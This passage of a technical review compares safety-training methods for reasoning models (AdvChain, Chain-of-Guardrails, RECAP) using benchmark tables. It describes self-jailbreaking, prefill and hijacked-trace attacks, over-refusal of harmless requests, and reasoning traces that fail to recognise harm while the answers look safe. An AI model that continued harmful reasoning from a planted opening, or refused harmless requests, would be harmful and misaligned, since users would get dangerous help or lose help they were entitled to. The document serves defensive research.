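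They also sorted these failures by the reasoning that led the model to answer. In 57% of R1's self-jailbreaks, the reasoning was that answering would be acceptable with a warning added. In 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, for example as a student's question, and in the other 2% it was confused by the prompt's logic. The proportions were similar for four other models.

Most failures do start from a safe position, as Zhu and colleagues claim. The snowball comparison fits less well, because "answer, but add a warning" looks more like one bad decision than an error that compounds. Recovery training could still help, since the model needs to reverse a bad decision however it got there. But clean examples could also teach a model that adding a warning doesn't make a harmful answer safe.

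Mao and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning trace contributes to the harm by switching the reasoning mode of three Qwen3 models on and off. With reasoning on, the share of harmful answers rose from 35% to 41% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32% to 36% for the 14-billion one, and from 31% to 42% for the 32-billion one. Most of the harmful answers would probably have occurred without reasoning. Jiang and colleagues had found that forcing the distilled models to think for longer made them safer. The two results are compatible because lengthening an existing trace is a different change from adding one.

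### Writing the mistake and the correction

AdvChain has two kinds of training sample. A temptation-correction sample is for harmful requests, and its construction has four stages:

1. Start with a harmful request and a safe trace that ends in a refusal. A teacher model can write this trace, but Zhu and colleagues simply took the requests, traces and final answers from STAR-1.
2. Have the teacher model choose a point where a change of direction would be plausible and insert a temptation. In this passage the reasoning starts to justify the request and to consider how to answer it.
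3. Have the teacher write a correction that identifies the danger, rebuts the justification and steers back towards refusal.
4. Join the pieces together and, if necessary, smooth the transitions. The final answer is still a refusal.

If the original trace has steps c(1) to c(n) and the insertion comes after step k, the new trace is

c(1), …, c(k), temptation, correction, c(k+1), …, c(n)

Hesitation-correction samples cover harmless requests and are built in the same stages. Each starts from a helpful trace, taken from the 915 harmless examples that Wang and colleagues made to reduce STAR-1's over-refusal. The inserted mistake is a passage that wrongly treats the request as dangerous and ends in a decision to refuse. The correction points out this error and returns to helping.

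The invented example below shows the structure of both.

| Part of the trace | Harmful request: write a message that poses as someone's bank | Harmless request: how to kill a frozen program |
|---|---|---|
| Original opening | The user wants a message that looks as if a bank sent it. Its purpose would be to deceive the reader. | The user has a program that has stopped responding and wants to close it. |
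| Inserted mistake | Perhaps this is for a staff training exercise. In that case I could plan what the message should contain. | The word "kill" suggests violence. It may be safer to refuse. |
| Inserted correction | Nothing in the request mentions training, and the message would deceive real customers just as well. I shouldn't plan it. | "Kill" is the normal term for stopping a program, and nobody would be hurt. There is no reason to refuse. |
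| Original continuation | I will decline and offer to explain how to recognise such messages. | I will explain how to close it, depending on the operating system. |

The hesitation contains a mistake but no harmful reasoning. If these samples reduce over-refusal, that is some evidence that practising corrections helps, but not evidence about the effect of exposure to harmful steps.

To check the data, the team scored the steps of their temptation samples on the same five-point safety scale. The scores rose in the middle of the trace and then fell, while the scores for STAR-1's traces stayed low throughout. This also suggests that STAR-1 contains very little harmful reasoning, which its filters alone could not guarantee.

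In AdvChain, a teacher model writes both the flawed reasoning and the correction, although Zhu and colleagues describe the method as training models to recover from their own flawed reasoning. In DAgger, the learner makes the mistakes and the expert supplies only the corrections. AdvChain therefore covers only the mistakes that the teacher generates, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these may not include every kind of violation. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this limitation its main criticism of fixed, expert-written recovery traces.

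### The training run

The final dataset has 800 temptation-correction and 200 hesitation-correction samples. The training objective is to maximise

Σ log p(whole trace, final answer | request)

The loss sums over every token of the traces in all 1,000 samples, including the temptations. Most other recovery methods leave the harmful text out of the loss. Qi and colleagues excluded their harmful openings, and *STAR-S* (2026) excludes flawed reasoning, explicitly to prevent the model from learning it. Each temptation sample demonstrates one slip and one recovery, so AdvChain's objective could in principle raise both the slip rate and the recovery rate.

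Zhu and colleagues trained the distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Each run lasted five epochs with 128 samples per update, or only about 40 updates in total.

AdvChain compared its dataset with three others of the same size, 1,000 examples. Two were STAR-1 and a subset of SafeChain. The third, UnsafeChain, contains prompts that a model failed to refuse, with the failed responses rewritten to be safe. AdvChain also tested the released RealSafe-R1 model, which was trained on 15,000 examples. Llama Guard 3 judged whether final answers were harmful, and a search for typical refusal phrases identified refusals.

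Besides the usual benchmarks, AdvChain includes a prefill test built from 150 prompts that the 7-billion-parameter distilled model had safely refused. A teacher model rewrote each safe reasoning trace to include a thought that turns from refusal towards compliance. The tested model then had to continue from this hijacked trace.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. The first four columns are attack success rates and the last two are over-refusal rates, so lower is better in every column. SafeUnlearning is another set of jailbreak prompts.

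| Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak, jailbreaks | SafeUnlearning | Hijacked traces | XSTest over-refusal | WildJailbreak over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 26.0% | 45.4% | 74.7% | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| STAR-1 | 6.0% | 17.3% | 28.1% | 54.7% | 42.0% | 33.3% |
| SafeChain (1,000) | 38.0% | 24.0% | 39.7% | 44.0% | 28.8% | 14.7% |
| UnsafeChain (1,000) | 27.0% | 19.3% | 34.9% | 60.7% | 24.8% | 21.3% |
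| RealSafe-R1 (15,000) | 2.5% | 4.8% | 8.1% | 14.7% | 66.4% | 60.6% |
| AdvChain | 2.0% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 18.0% | 12.7% |

The untrained model refused all 150 prompts in the hijacked-trace test when it wrote its own trace. With a single bad turn inserted into the trace, it gave a harmful answer three times out of four, a recovery rate of about 25%. STAR-1 raised that rate to 45% and AdvChain raised it to 91%.

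AdvChain outperforms STAR-1 by 45 points on hijacked traces, 8 on WildJailbreak's jailbreaks and 4 on StrongREJECT's direct requests. The slip-and-recovery formula predicts this pattern.

However, the hijacked traces closely resemble AdvChain's training data, although the prompts differ. In both, a teacher model inserts a turn towards compliance into a safe trace. The jailbreak results are better evidence of generalisation, because those tests don't insert anything into the trace. Attacks succeeded roughly half as often against AdvChain as against STAR-1 on WildJailbreak, and a third as often on SafeUnlearning.

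AdvChain also made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It refused 80% of WildJailbreak's harmful jailbreaks, compared with 45% for STAR-1, and refused far fewer harmless requests. These figures come from a search for refusal phrases, which is a crude measure. On the hijacked traces, the untrained model's rates of harmful answers and refusals add up to 110%, so at least a tenth of its answers must have contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content. But an error of that size is very unlikely to reverse the difference between 18% and 42% on XSTest.

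#### RealSafe-R1 and the case for more clean data

RealSafe-R1, which was trained only on refusals, is AdvChain's strongest rival in this comparison. It was safer than AdvChain on WildJailbreak, SafeUnlearning and HarmBench, and about equal on StrongREJECT. It also resisted hijacked traces well, giving 22 harmful answers out of 150 compared with AdvChain's 14, a difference that could be due to chance. So a model can learn to recover from a bad step without anyone deliberately writing bad steps into its training data, though RealSafe-R1's loose filter may have let some harmful reasoning through by accident.

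RealSafe-R1 refused 66% of XSTest's harmless prompts and 61% of WildJailbreak's, compared with 18% and 13% for AdvChain. This over-refusal may entirely explain its resistance to hijacking, since a model that refuses most things that look suspicious will also tend to refuse after a suspicious turn in its own reasoning trace. AdvChain reached a similar level of safety with a fifteenth of the data and little more over-refusal than the untrained model. However, RealSafe-R1's over-refusal may come more from the lack of harmless requests in its training data than from training on clean refusals.

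#### Other models

AdvChain's advantage over STAR-1 depends on the model. On WildJailbreak's jailbreaks, attack success on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model was 12% with AdvChain and 27% with STAR-1, and on Qwen3-1.7B it was 14% and 23%. On Qwen3-4B the rates were closer, at 11% and 13%, and STAR-1 did slightly better on StrongREJECT's direct requests, with attack success of 0.5% against AdvChain's 1.0%.

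AdvChain's advantage over STAR-1 on hijacked traces shrinks even more with Qwen3-4B. The model gave harmful answers on 30% of these traces before training, 13% after STAR-1 and 9% after AdvChain. The trained versions gave 19 and 13 harmful answers out of 150, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap may be smaller because the hijacked traces started out as the distilled model's reasoning and may be less persuasive to a Qwen3 model, or because Qwen3-4B already recovers well and has less to gain. AdvChain kept a clear lead over STAR-1 on SafeUnlearning, where attack success was 17% versus 37%, and on XSTest, where over-refusal was 13% versus 27%.

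Reasoning ability hardly changed. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 0.6 points on MATH-500 but lost 2.0 on AIME 2024 and 1.1 on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-4B lost between 0.6 and 1.9 points on the same three tests.

### What the comparison with STAR-1 isolates

AdvChain rewrites STAR-1's own traces, so the two datasets share their harmful requests and much of their wording. Safety methods being compared usually differ in far more ways, but the inserted mistakes are not the only difference between these two datasets.

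AdvChain replaces a fifth of the harmful examples with harmless ones, while the STAR-1 baseline has no harmless examples. In Wang and colleagues' tests, plain harmless examples alone reduced over-refusal by 9 points. Over-refusal fell by 24 points with AdvChain's 200 hesitation samples, so the written hesitations may also help, although the two experiments used different models and counted refusals differently. The harmless samples probably don't explain AdvChain's gain in safety, because Wang and colleagues' harmless examples slightly lowered safety.

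Another difference is that the teacher's rewriting adds a strong rebuttal to each trace. More forceful arguments for refusing might help a model even if no temptation came before them. Rewriting can also make a trace longer and more explicit about the danger.

Zhu and colleagues trained AdvChain at a learning rate of 0.0001 and say they ran the baselines with their default settings. For STAR-1, Wang and colleagues give a default rate of 0.00001, with the same five epochs and 128 examples per update. In a run of about 40 updates, a tenfold higher rate lets the weights move roughly ten times as far, so STAR-1 may have had less effect on the model. The higher rate could explain part of the lower attack success against AdvChain. It wouldn't explain AdvChain's low over-refusal, because a higher rate alone would probably have made STAR-1 over-refuse more.

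Zhu and colleagues also varied the proportions of the two kinds of sample while keeping the total at 1,000. More temptation samples lowered attack success, and more hesitation samples reduced refusals of harmless requests. This shows that both kinds are useful, but not that the mistakes in them help, because every temptation sample is also an example of refusing a harmful request and every hesitation sample is an example of answering a harmless one. Replacing plain refusals with plain helpful answers should produce the same trend, much as it did for Wang and colleagues.

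Zhu and colleagues don't report a control trained at the same learning rate on 800 of STAR-1's refusals and 200 plain helpful answers, with the same teacher strengthening every trace but inserting no mistakes. That control would show whether the inserted mistakes caused the gains. Without it, they are a convincing explanation only for the large gain on hijacked traces from the distilled model, where the test closely matches the training. For jailbreaks, they are one of several possible explanations.

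#### How strong the STAR-1 baseline was

Other groups' measurements of the same STAR-1-trained model give some idea of whether Zhu and colleagues' baseline was unusually weak. The table converts the scores to attack success and over-refusal rates. One source, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), measured only over-refusal on these tests.

| Measured by | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak, jailbreaks | XSTest over-refusal, before and after STAR-1 |
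|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 6.0% | 17.3% | 16.8%, then 42.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.0% | 12.4% | not given for this model |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 1.9% | 25.0% | 8.8%, then 26.4% |
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | not tested | not tested | 1.6%, then 36.4% |

On jailbreaks, the STAR-1 baseline falls between the other two groups' measurements. It looks a little weak on direct requests, because AdvChain's 2.0% is no better than what those groups found for STAR-1. The over-refusal figures vary widely, but every group that measured before and after training found that STAR-1 raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 18 to 35 points. AdvChain raised it by 1.2 points, so its low over-refusal is probably real, and it may matter more to users than the extra safety.

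### Removing the harmful step or keeping it

The temptations a teacher model invents may not resemble the mistakes that a model makes on its own. Chain-of-Guardrails, a method by Mao and colleagues, instead collects a model's own unsafe traces and has the same model repair them. One version removes the harmful reasoning and the other keeps it and adds a correction, which allows a direct comparison between clean and flawed traces.

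The procedure first divides each trace into risk awareness (whether the request could cause harm), risk analysis (what the user probably intends and how serious the harm would be) and response strategy (how to respond). A classifier then checks whether the trace contains a self-jailbreak and, if so, which type. The repair instruction depends on the type, so a trace that relied on a warning gets a different instruction from one that reinterpreted the request.

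In Safety Recomposition, the model keeps its original recognition of the risk but rewrites the risk analysis and the response strategy so that both are safe. It doesn't deliberately leave any harmful step in the trace. Training then covers the whole repaired trace and the answer.

Safety Backtrack keeps the original reasoning unchanged and adds a self-check at the end of the trace, written by the model, that reexamines the faulty decision. A new, safe answer follows. Training covers only the self-check and the answer, so the unsafe reasoning serves as context but the model doesn't learn to write it. When Mao and colleagues trained on the full trace instead, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8% to 22%.

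In the earlier formula, recomposition should mainly lower the slip rate, because it trains the model to reason safely from the start. Backtracking should mainly raise the recovery rate. Its loss does not cover the early reasoning, so any change to that reasoning is a side effect.

The team turned 15,000 harmful requests into about 14,000 training examples and trained Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters for three epochs. The safety figure below is the average attack success rate over five tests: StrongREJECT, WildJailbreak, Sorry-Bench's 440 harmful requests, and the JailbreakBench prompts under two automated attacks, PAIR and GCG. The reasoning figure is average accuracy on GPQA, AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the HumanEval programming test.

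| Model and measure | No safety training | Harmful step removed | Harmful step kept and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, attack success | 41.7% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, attack success | 36.3% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, attack success | 39.8% | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning accuracy | 81.3% | 79.9% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning accuracy | 83.6% | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning accuracy | 85.8% | 84.9% | 83.6% |

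Keeping the harmful step gave no advantage in safety. The two versions tied on the smallest model, and removing the step worked better on the largest, where it lowered attack success from 9% to 3% on WildJailbreak and from 15% to 7% on Sorry-Bench. Removal also did better on Sorry-Bench at both other sizes. The corrected version did better in a few places, with no consistent pattern. For example, PAIR attacks on the 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 18% of the time with the corrected version and 22% with the step removed.

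This is stronger evidence than AdvChain's comparison with STAR-1, because the two versions, recomposition and backtracking, shared the same prompts, starting models, author of the repairs and training settings. It counts against the idea that exposure is necessary for good results on jailbreaks. But recomposition trains the model on the entire trace, and backtracking on only the last part. Backtracking also places every correction at the end, after the model has settled on a strategy, whereas AdvChain inserts corrections partway through. A version that corrected the mistake as soon as it appeared might have done better.

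Both versions of Chain-of-Guardrails, which repair a model's own traces, also preserved reasoning accuracy better than STAR-1. On these Qwen3 models, STAR-1 lowered average reasoning accuracy by 1.7, 4.0 and 8.8 points from the smallest to the largest, while neither version of Chain-of-Guardrails lowered it by more than 2.2. STAR-1 also shortened the 8-billion-parameter model's average trace on GPQA from about 7,600 tokens to 3,400, compared with 5,200 after recomposition and 6,500 after backtracking. R1's own distilled models had lost little accuracy when trained on STAR-1, which fits the idea that the safety tax depends on how far the training text is from what the model would write itself. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Chain-of-Guardrails also used a fifth of STAR-1's learning rate, and Qwen3-4B lost less than two points on any test after training on AdvChain's rewritten R1 traces.

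*Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues list it among methods that use direct preference optimisation. Mao and colleagues did not compare Chain-of-Guardrails with this method or with AdvChain.

Their main tests also leave out over-refusal, even though all the requests they collected for training were harmful. None of the five safety tests makes the model continue from a harmful prefill, which matters more for the question of exposure. Backtracking gives a model thousands of examples of leaving a harmful line of reasoning, while recomposition gives it none. If exposure has a benefit that clean traces can't supply, it should show up when models trained with each method have to continue from something like AdvChain's hijacked traces.

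## RECAP: reinforcement learning from misleading openings

RECAP (Robust Safety Alignment via Counter-Aligned Prefilling) trains a reasoning model by reinforcement learning and starts some of its attempts with misleading reasoning. Peng and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released the method in October 2025 and revised the paper in 2026. They compare it with the same algorithm on the same prompts without the misleading openings, which leaves fewer rival explanations than AdvChain's comparison with STAR-1. RECAP also gives the model no written correction to copy, so the model has to recover on its own. It earns a reward if its final answer suits the request.

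### What 200 words of borrowed reasoning can do

Before training, the team measured how strongly the start of a reasoning trace affects the rest. They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, the least safe of its family, on StrongREJECT's harmful requests and saved the first 200 words of each trace. They then had other models continue from those words. They repeated the test with openings from the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, the safest of the family. GPT-4o judged the final answers, and the table gives the safety scores.

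| Model | Own reasoning | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 14.0% | not tested | 51.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

Peng and colleagues summarise these results as a 36.4% fall and a 91.7% rise, which are averages of the relative changes in four distilled models. In percentage points, the mean score fell by about 21 with the unsafe openings and rose by about 20 with the safer ones. The rise looks much bigger in relative terms because the smallest model's score went from 14% to 51%, an increase of 265%. The 14-billion-parameter model gained less than 2 points.

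The unsafe openings are the reasoning a weakly trained model produces when given a harmful request. Although nobody wrote them to be persuasive, they halved the 32-billion-parameter model's score, leaving it below the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. A good score on ordinary requests is evidently a poor guide to how a model handles an unsafe opening. Qwen3-4B, which comes from another family and on its own reasons more safely than even the safest distilled model, lost 19 points with the small model's openings and 11 with the large one's.

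Models also pick up needless caution when they continue from another model's reasoning. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the 32-billion-parameter model was helpful 97% of the time with its own reasoning and 88% of the time when it continued from Qwen3-4B's more cautious reasoning. Qwen3-4B was helpful 84% of the time with its own reasoning and 93% of the time when it continued from the larger model's. RECAP therefore uses unsafe openings for harmful requests and over-cautious openings for harmless ones.

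The effect was smaller in mathematics. With openings from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 7 points for the 32-billion-parameter model and by 1 to 4 points for the three models of intermediate size. Most of these openings were probably sound, since the small model solves 78% of the problems, whereas 86% of its answers on StrongREJECT were unsafe. The smaller effect therefore does not show that models recover more easily from bad mathematics than from harmful reasoning.

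### Making the misleading openings

The training set has 5,000 prompts. Of these, 1,000 are harmful requests from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, 1,000 are the kind of harmless request that models tend to refuse, taken from STAR-1, and 3,000 are mathematics problems. Peng and colleagues wanted to imitate a realistic training run, in which a developer works on safety, helpfulness and reasoning at the same time. The procedure is as follows:

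1. For each harmful request, sample five reasoning traces from the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Keep one that Llama Guard classifies as unsafe. If it classifies none as unsafe, keep the trace to which it gives the lowest probability of being safe.
2. For the harmless requests, first fine-tune the same 7-billion-parameter model on the harmful part of STAR-1 alone. This produces a model that refuses too much. Record its reasoning on the harmless requests.
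3. Cut each saved trace to its first 500 words.
4. Attach these openings to half of the 2,000 safety and helpfulness prompts. The other half, and all the mathematics problems, get no opening.
5. Have the model in training make 16 attempts at each prompt, continuing from the opening where there is one.
6. Score each attempt's final answer and update the model.

Only about a fifth of the training prompts carry a misleading opening. The two 7-billion-parameter models produce all the openings before training, and the openings don't change during it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore also apply their criticism of fixed recovery traces to RECAP.

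The reward depends on the type of prompt. For harmful requests, it is a graded safety score from Granite Guardian, an IBM safety classifier. For harmless requests, a Llama model gives 1 point for a helpful answer, 0.5 for one whose helpfulness is unclear, and 0 for a refusal. For math problems, the reward is for a correct answer. None of these rewards depends on the reasoning trace.

### The objective, and one prompt followed through it

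RECAP uses DAPO, the revised form of GRPO, with one change: the sum starts after the prefill. Leaving out the averaging over prompts, the model maximises

J = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρ(i,t) · A(i), clip(ρ(i,t), 0.8, 1.28) · A(i) ), for t > L

Here i counts the attempts and t the tokens within an attempt. L is the number of tokens in the prefill (zero if there is none), and N is the total number of tokens the model itself wrote across all attempts. A(i) is the attempt's advantage, as in GRPO. The ratio ρ(i,t) is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Clipping limits how far a single batch can move the model. Once a token in a good attempt has become 28% more probable, or a token in a bad attempt 20% less probable, it no longer contributes to the update.

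The sum skips the prefill, so RECAP's update, unlike AdvChain's, never directly raises the probability of the harmful opening. The opening serves only as context, and the update trains what the model writes after it.

Suppose, for example, that a harmful request has an unsafe opening attached and the model makes four attempts. The example uses four instead of 16 to keep the arithmetic short.

| What the model does after the opening | Reward | Advantage |
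|---|---|---|
| Objects at once and refuses | 0.8 | +0.85 |
| Carries on planning for a paragraph, then objects and refuses | 0.9 | +1.13 |
| Follows the plan and answers with a warning attached | 0.2 | −0.85 |
| Follows the plan and answers in full | 0.1 | −1.13 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so a reward of 0.9 gives an advantage of 0.4 / 0.354, or 1.13. The update makes both refusals more likely and both harmful continuations less likely.

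The attempt that spent an extra paragraph on harmful planning gets the highest advantage because its refusal happened to score slightly better. All its tokens share that advantage, so the update also makes that planning more probable. When only the answer is rewarded, traces can be worse than the answers they lead to. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) retrained two models with RECAP and found that 99% of their answers under a harmful prefill were safe, but only 58% and 71% of their traces recognised the harm and acted on it.

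If the same request is given without an opening to a model that already refuses it reliably, the four rewards might be 0.95, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.94. Their standard deviation is 0.007, and dividing by it turns a difference of one hundredth into an advantage of 1.41, larger than any in the table. The model would be learning mostly from noise in the classifier. DAPO prevents this by discarding prompts on which every attempt succeeds. With graded rewards, an attempt counts as a success if it scores above a set threshold. Attaching an unsafe opening can make some attempts fail again, so the request can be used for training again.

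### Results against DAPO on the same prompts

Peng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model and the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model for one pass through the data. Their main baseline is outcome-only reinforcement learning with DAPO on the same 5,000 prompts, with no openings attached. The comparison measures what training on supplied harmful reasoning adds beyond learning from the model's own mistakes.

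The first four rows below are safety scores. The next two give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered helpfully, and the last three give mathematics accuracy. An AIME 2024 problem counts as solved if at least one of the model's 16 tries is correct. Every figure is an average over three runs.

| Test | 8B untrained | 8B DAPO | 8B RECAP | 14B untrained | 14B DAPO | 14B RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
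| StrongREJECT | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 68.69 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| StrongREJECT, prefilled | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 49.20 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 34.40 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Fortress | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 57.91 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| XSTest, harmless | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.00 | 96.80 | 96.80 |
| Fortress, harmless | 90.00 | 82.80 | 91.80 | 95.00 | 95.00 | 97.60 |
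| MATH-500 | 81.13 | 83.07 | 84.33 | 87.33 | 89.07 | 89.73 |
| GSM8K | 91.04 | 93.49 | 93.50 | 94.76 | 97.24 | 97.88 |
| AIME 2024 | 71.11 | 64.45 | 72.22 | 84.44 | 85.56 | 85.56 |

DAPO left little room for improvement on plain harmful requests, where RECAP added 3 points for the smaller model and none for the larger one. The gap between the two methods was widest on prefilled requests, where the smaller model gave about 65 unsafe answers out of 313 with DAPO and 4 with RECAP.

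The jailbreak results matter more for ordinary use. Unsafe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 27% to 11% for the smaller model and from 22% to 8% for the larger one. Even so, DAPO alone accounts for about three quarters of each model's total improvement over its untrained version. On Fortress, by contrast, DAPO added 8 and 10 points to the untrained models' scores, and RECAP added a further 18 and 12.

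DAPO is a rather weak baseline on Fortress, though. Peng and colleagues also trained both models on STAR-1's clean refusals, and these versions scored 78% and 79%, about 10 points above DAPO. RECAP beats STAR-1 by 8 points on the smaller model but by only 1 on the larger. On WildJailbreak, its lead over STAR-1 is still large, at 13 and 17 points.

#### How firm the over-refusal gain is

RECAP's effect on over-refusal is less clear than its effect on safety. In the main experiment, DAPO made the 8-billion-parameter model refuse many more harmless requests, lowering its XSTest score from 90% to 78%, while RECAP scored 92%. On the 14-billion-parameter model, DAPO caused no such drop, and the two methods tied.

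The smaller model's DAPO score also varies a good deal with the setup. It was 80% with the original GRPO algorithm, 89% with a plain safe-or-unsafe label in place of Granite Guardian's graded score, and 90% without the mathematics problems. RECAP scored 92% with GRPO and 95% with the plain label. These are gains of 12 and 6 points over the matching baselines, so the 14-point gain in the main table is at the high end of what to expect.

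The safety gains hold up better across the same changes. With GRPO, RECAP led by 15 points on WildJailbreak and 16 on Fortress, close to the main result. With plain labels, its lead shrank to 9 and 11 points. The baseline scored almost the same on WildJailbreak with either kind of reward, while RECAP scored nearly 7 points lower with plain labels. Graded scores may matter more when many attempts go partly wrong, as they tend to after a bad opening, because a mild failure and a serious one get the same label.

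#### Human judges, mathematics and length

Granite Guardian supplied the training reward, so a model could have learned to score well on that classifier without becoming safer. To check, three human annotators rated 250 responses from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. They judged 82.0% of the DAPO model's responses safe and 92.8% of the RECAP model's. GPT-4o, which judged most of the main tests, put the figures at 82.4% and 93.6% for the same responses. Its agreement with the human majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

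The mathematics results support only the conclusion that RECAP does no harm. Its leads over DAPO on MATH-500 are 1.3 and 0.7 points, with standard deviations between runs of 0.3 to 0.8. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so RECAP's 8-point lead there is a difference of between two and three problems. RECAP attached no openings to mathematics prompts, and the team doesn't claim to know what caused the small gains.

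The 14-billion-parameter RECAP model's average output, summed over all nine tests, was also only about 3% longer than the DAPO model's. The exception was plain harmful requests, where traces grew from 222 to 262 tokens and answers nearly doubled, from 149 to 292.

### Unsafe, safe and no openings compared

Misleading openings could help for reasons other than being unsafe. For instance, they add text to the context and lead the model to reasoning it might not reach by itself. The team's most informative ablation (an experiment that changes one ingredient and keeps the rest) tests this possibility. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts from STAR-1 with unsafe openings written by the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with STAR-1's own safe reasoning as the opening, or with no opening. The training also included harmless prompts without openings, but no mathematics.

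| Openings in training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 98.05 | 96.81 | 89.50 | 84.72 | 91.55 |
| None | 97.44 | 82.42 | 63.40 | 70.87 | 92.00 |
| Safe | 71.88 | 57.83 | 33.85 | 65.87 | 96.60 |

Training with safe openings did worse than training with none on every safety test. On WildJailbreak, the model trained with safe openings scored only 9 points above the untrained model and 56 points below the model trained with harmful openings. This is the paper's best evidence that the harmful content of the opening matters. All three runs used the same harmful prompts, algorithm and starting model, and both kinds of opening made the model continue from text it hadn't written. If any supplied text were enough, safe openings should have helped as well.

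Peng and colleagues explain that a model given a safe opening can earn a high reward just by continuing it, so it never practises correcting anything. The algorithm would also discard many of these prompts, because every attempt at them succeeds. If half the harmful prompts had no opening, as in the main experiment, those prompts should still have taught the model something. Perhaps there were too few of them, or the model came to depend on being given a safe opening.

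#### Harmful content or difficulty

The same explanation also supports a rival reading, in which unsafe openings work because they make easy prompts hard again. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant experiment in mathematics in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*. The learning signal gets stronger as the standard deviation of the reward increases. When the reward is 1 or 0, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. It is 0.22 when 95% succeed and peaks at 0.5 when half do.

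The researchers picked 2,147 problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model solved in at least 121, but not all, of 128 attempts. For each problem, they took one of the model's wrong attempts and cut it at the point where about half of the continuations still reached the right answer. They then trained the model starting from these wrong openings. The table gives the model's average accuracy over five mathematics tests.

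| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| The easy problems, no opening | 40.7% |
| The easy problems, wrong openings | 44.5% |
| The same number of harder problems, no opening | 44.0% |

The wrong openings helped a great deal on problems the model no longer learned from, but harder problems without openings helped almost as much. So in mathematics, most of the benefit seems to come from practising at the right level of difficulty, and adding wrong openings is one convenient way to do that.

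The same may be true of safety. RECAP's DAPO baseline was trained on plain harmful requests and ended up refusing nearly all such requests in the tests, so many of its training prompts had probably become too easy to be useful. The ablations show that the opening has to pull the model towards failure, but they don't include a DAPO run on jailbreak prompts that the model gets wrong about half the time, which would be needed to tell whether difficult prompts alone can match RECAP. A developer who already has plenty of difficult prompts may gain less from prefills than these figures suggest.

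Kim and colleagues also found a mild drawback. Models trained on wrong openings gained less from correct ones than other models did, because they were more likely to depart from them. The equivalent in safety would be a model that departs from sound reasoning and refuses harmless requests.

### How many openings, and how long

Helpfulness did fall in some of the remaining ablations. The team varied the share of harmful prompts with an unsafe opening, then the length of the opening. Harmless prompts again had no openings, so these runs lacked the over-cautious ones that RECAP normally includes to keep the model from refusing too much.

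| Setting | StrongREJECT, prefilled | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest, harmless | Fortress, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No openings | 87.54 | 69.15 | 71.32 | 90.40 | 92.00 |
| 25% of prompts | 95.21 | 67.15 | 71.92 | 96.00 | 94.40 |
| 50% of prompts | 96.46 | 79.25 | 80.40 | 92.00 | 94.13 |
| 75% of prompts | 96.81 | 85.79 | 85.18 | 91.16 | 90.40 |
| 100% of prompts | 97.44 | 80.40 | 82.66 | 89.80 | 88.80 |
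| 100 words | 92.97 | 73.85 | 79.77 | 92.40 | 94.80 |
| 300 words | 96.81 | 79.45 | 82.44 | 92.00 | 91.60 |
| 500 words | 98.39 | 83.71 | 82.99 | 91.20 | 91.72 |
| 700 words | 97.12 | 80.55 | 86.45 | 86.80 | 87.20 |

The model trained with an opening on every harmful prompt was less safe on jailbreaks than the one trained with openings on three quarters of them. Peng and colleagues think this is because the model never learns to begin safely by itself. The effect is modest, because the model with openings on every harmful prompt still scored slightly higher on both jailbreak tests than the one with openings on half. It was less helpful than the latter, scoring 2 points lower on XSTest and 5 lower on Fortress's harmless prompts. The team chose half as a compromise, but a developer who cared mainly about jailbreaks might prefer three quarters.

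When only a quarter of the training prompts came with misleading openings, resistance to prefills rose by 8 points, but jailbreak scores hardly changed. A model can evidently learn to withstand bad openings without becoming much harder to jailbreak. Jailbreak scores improved only with more training on misleading openings.

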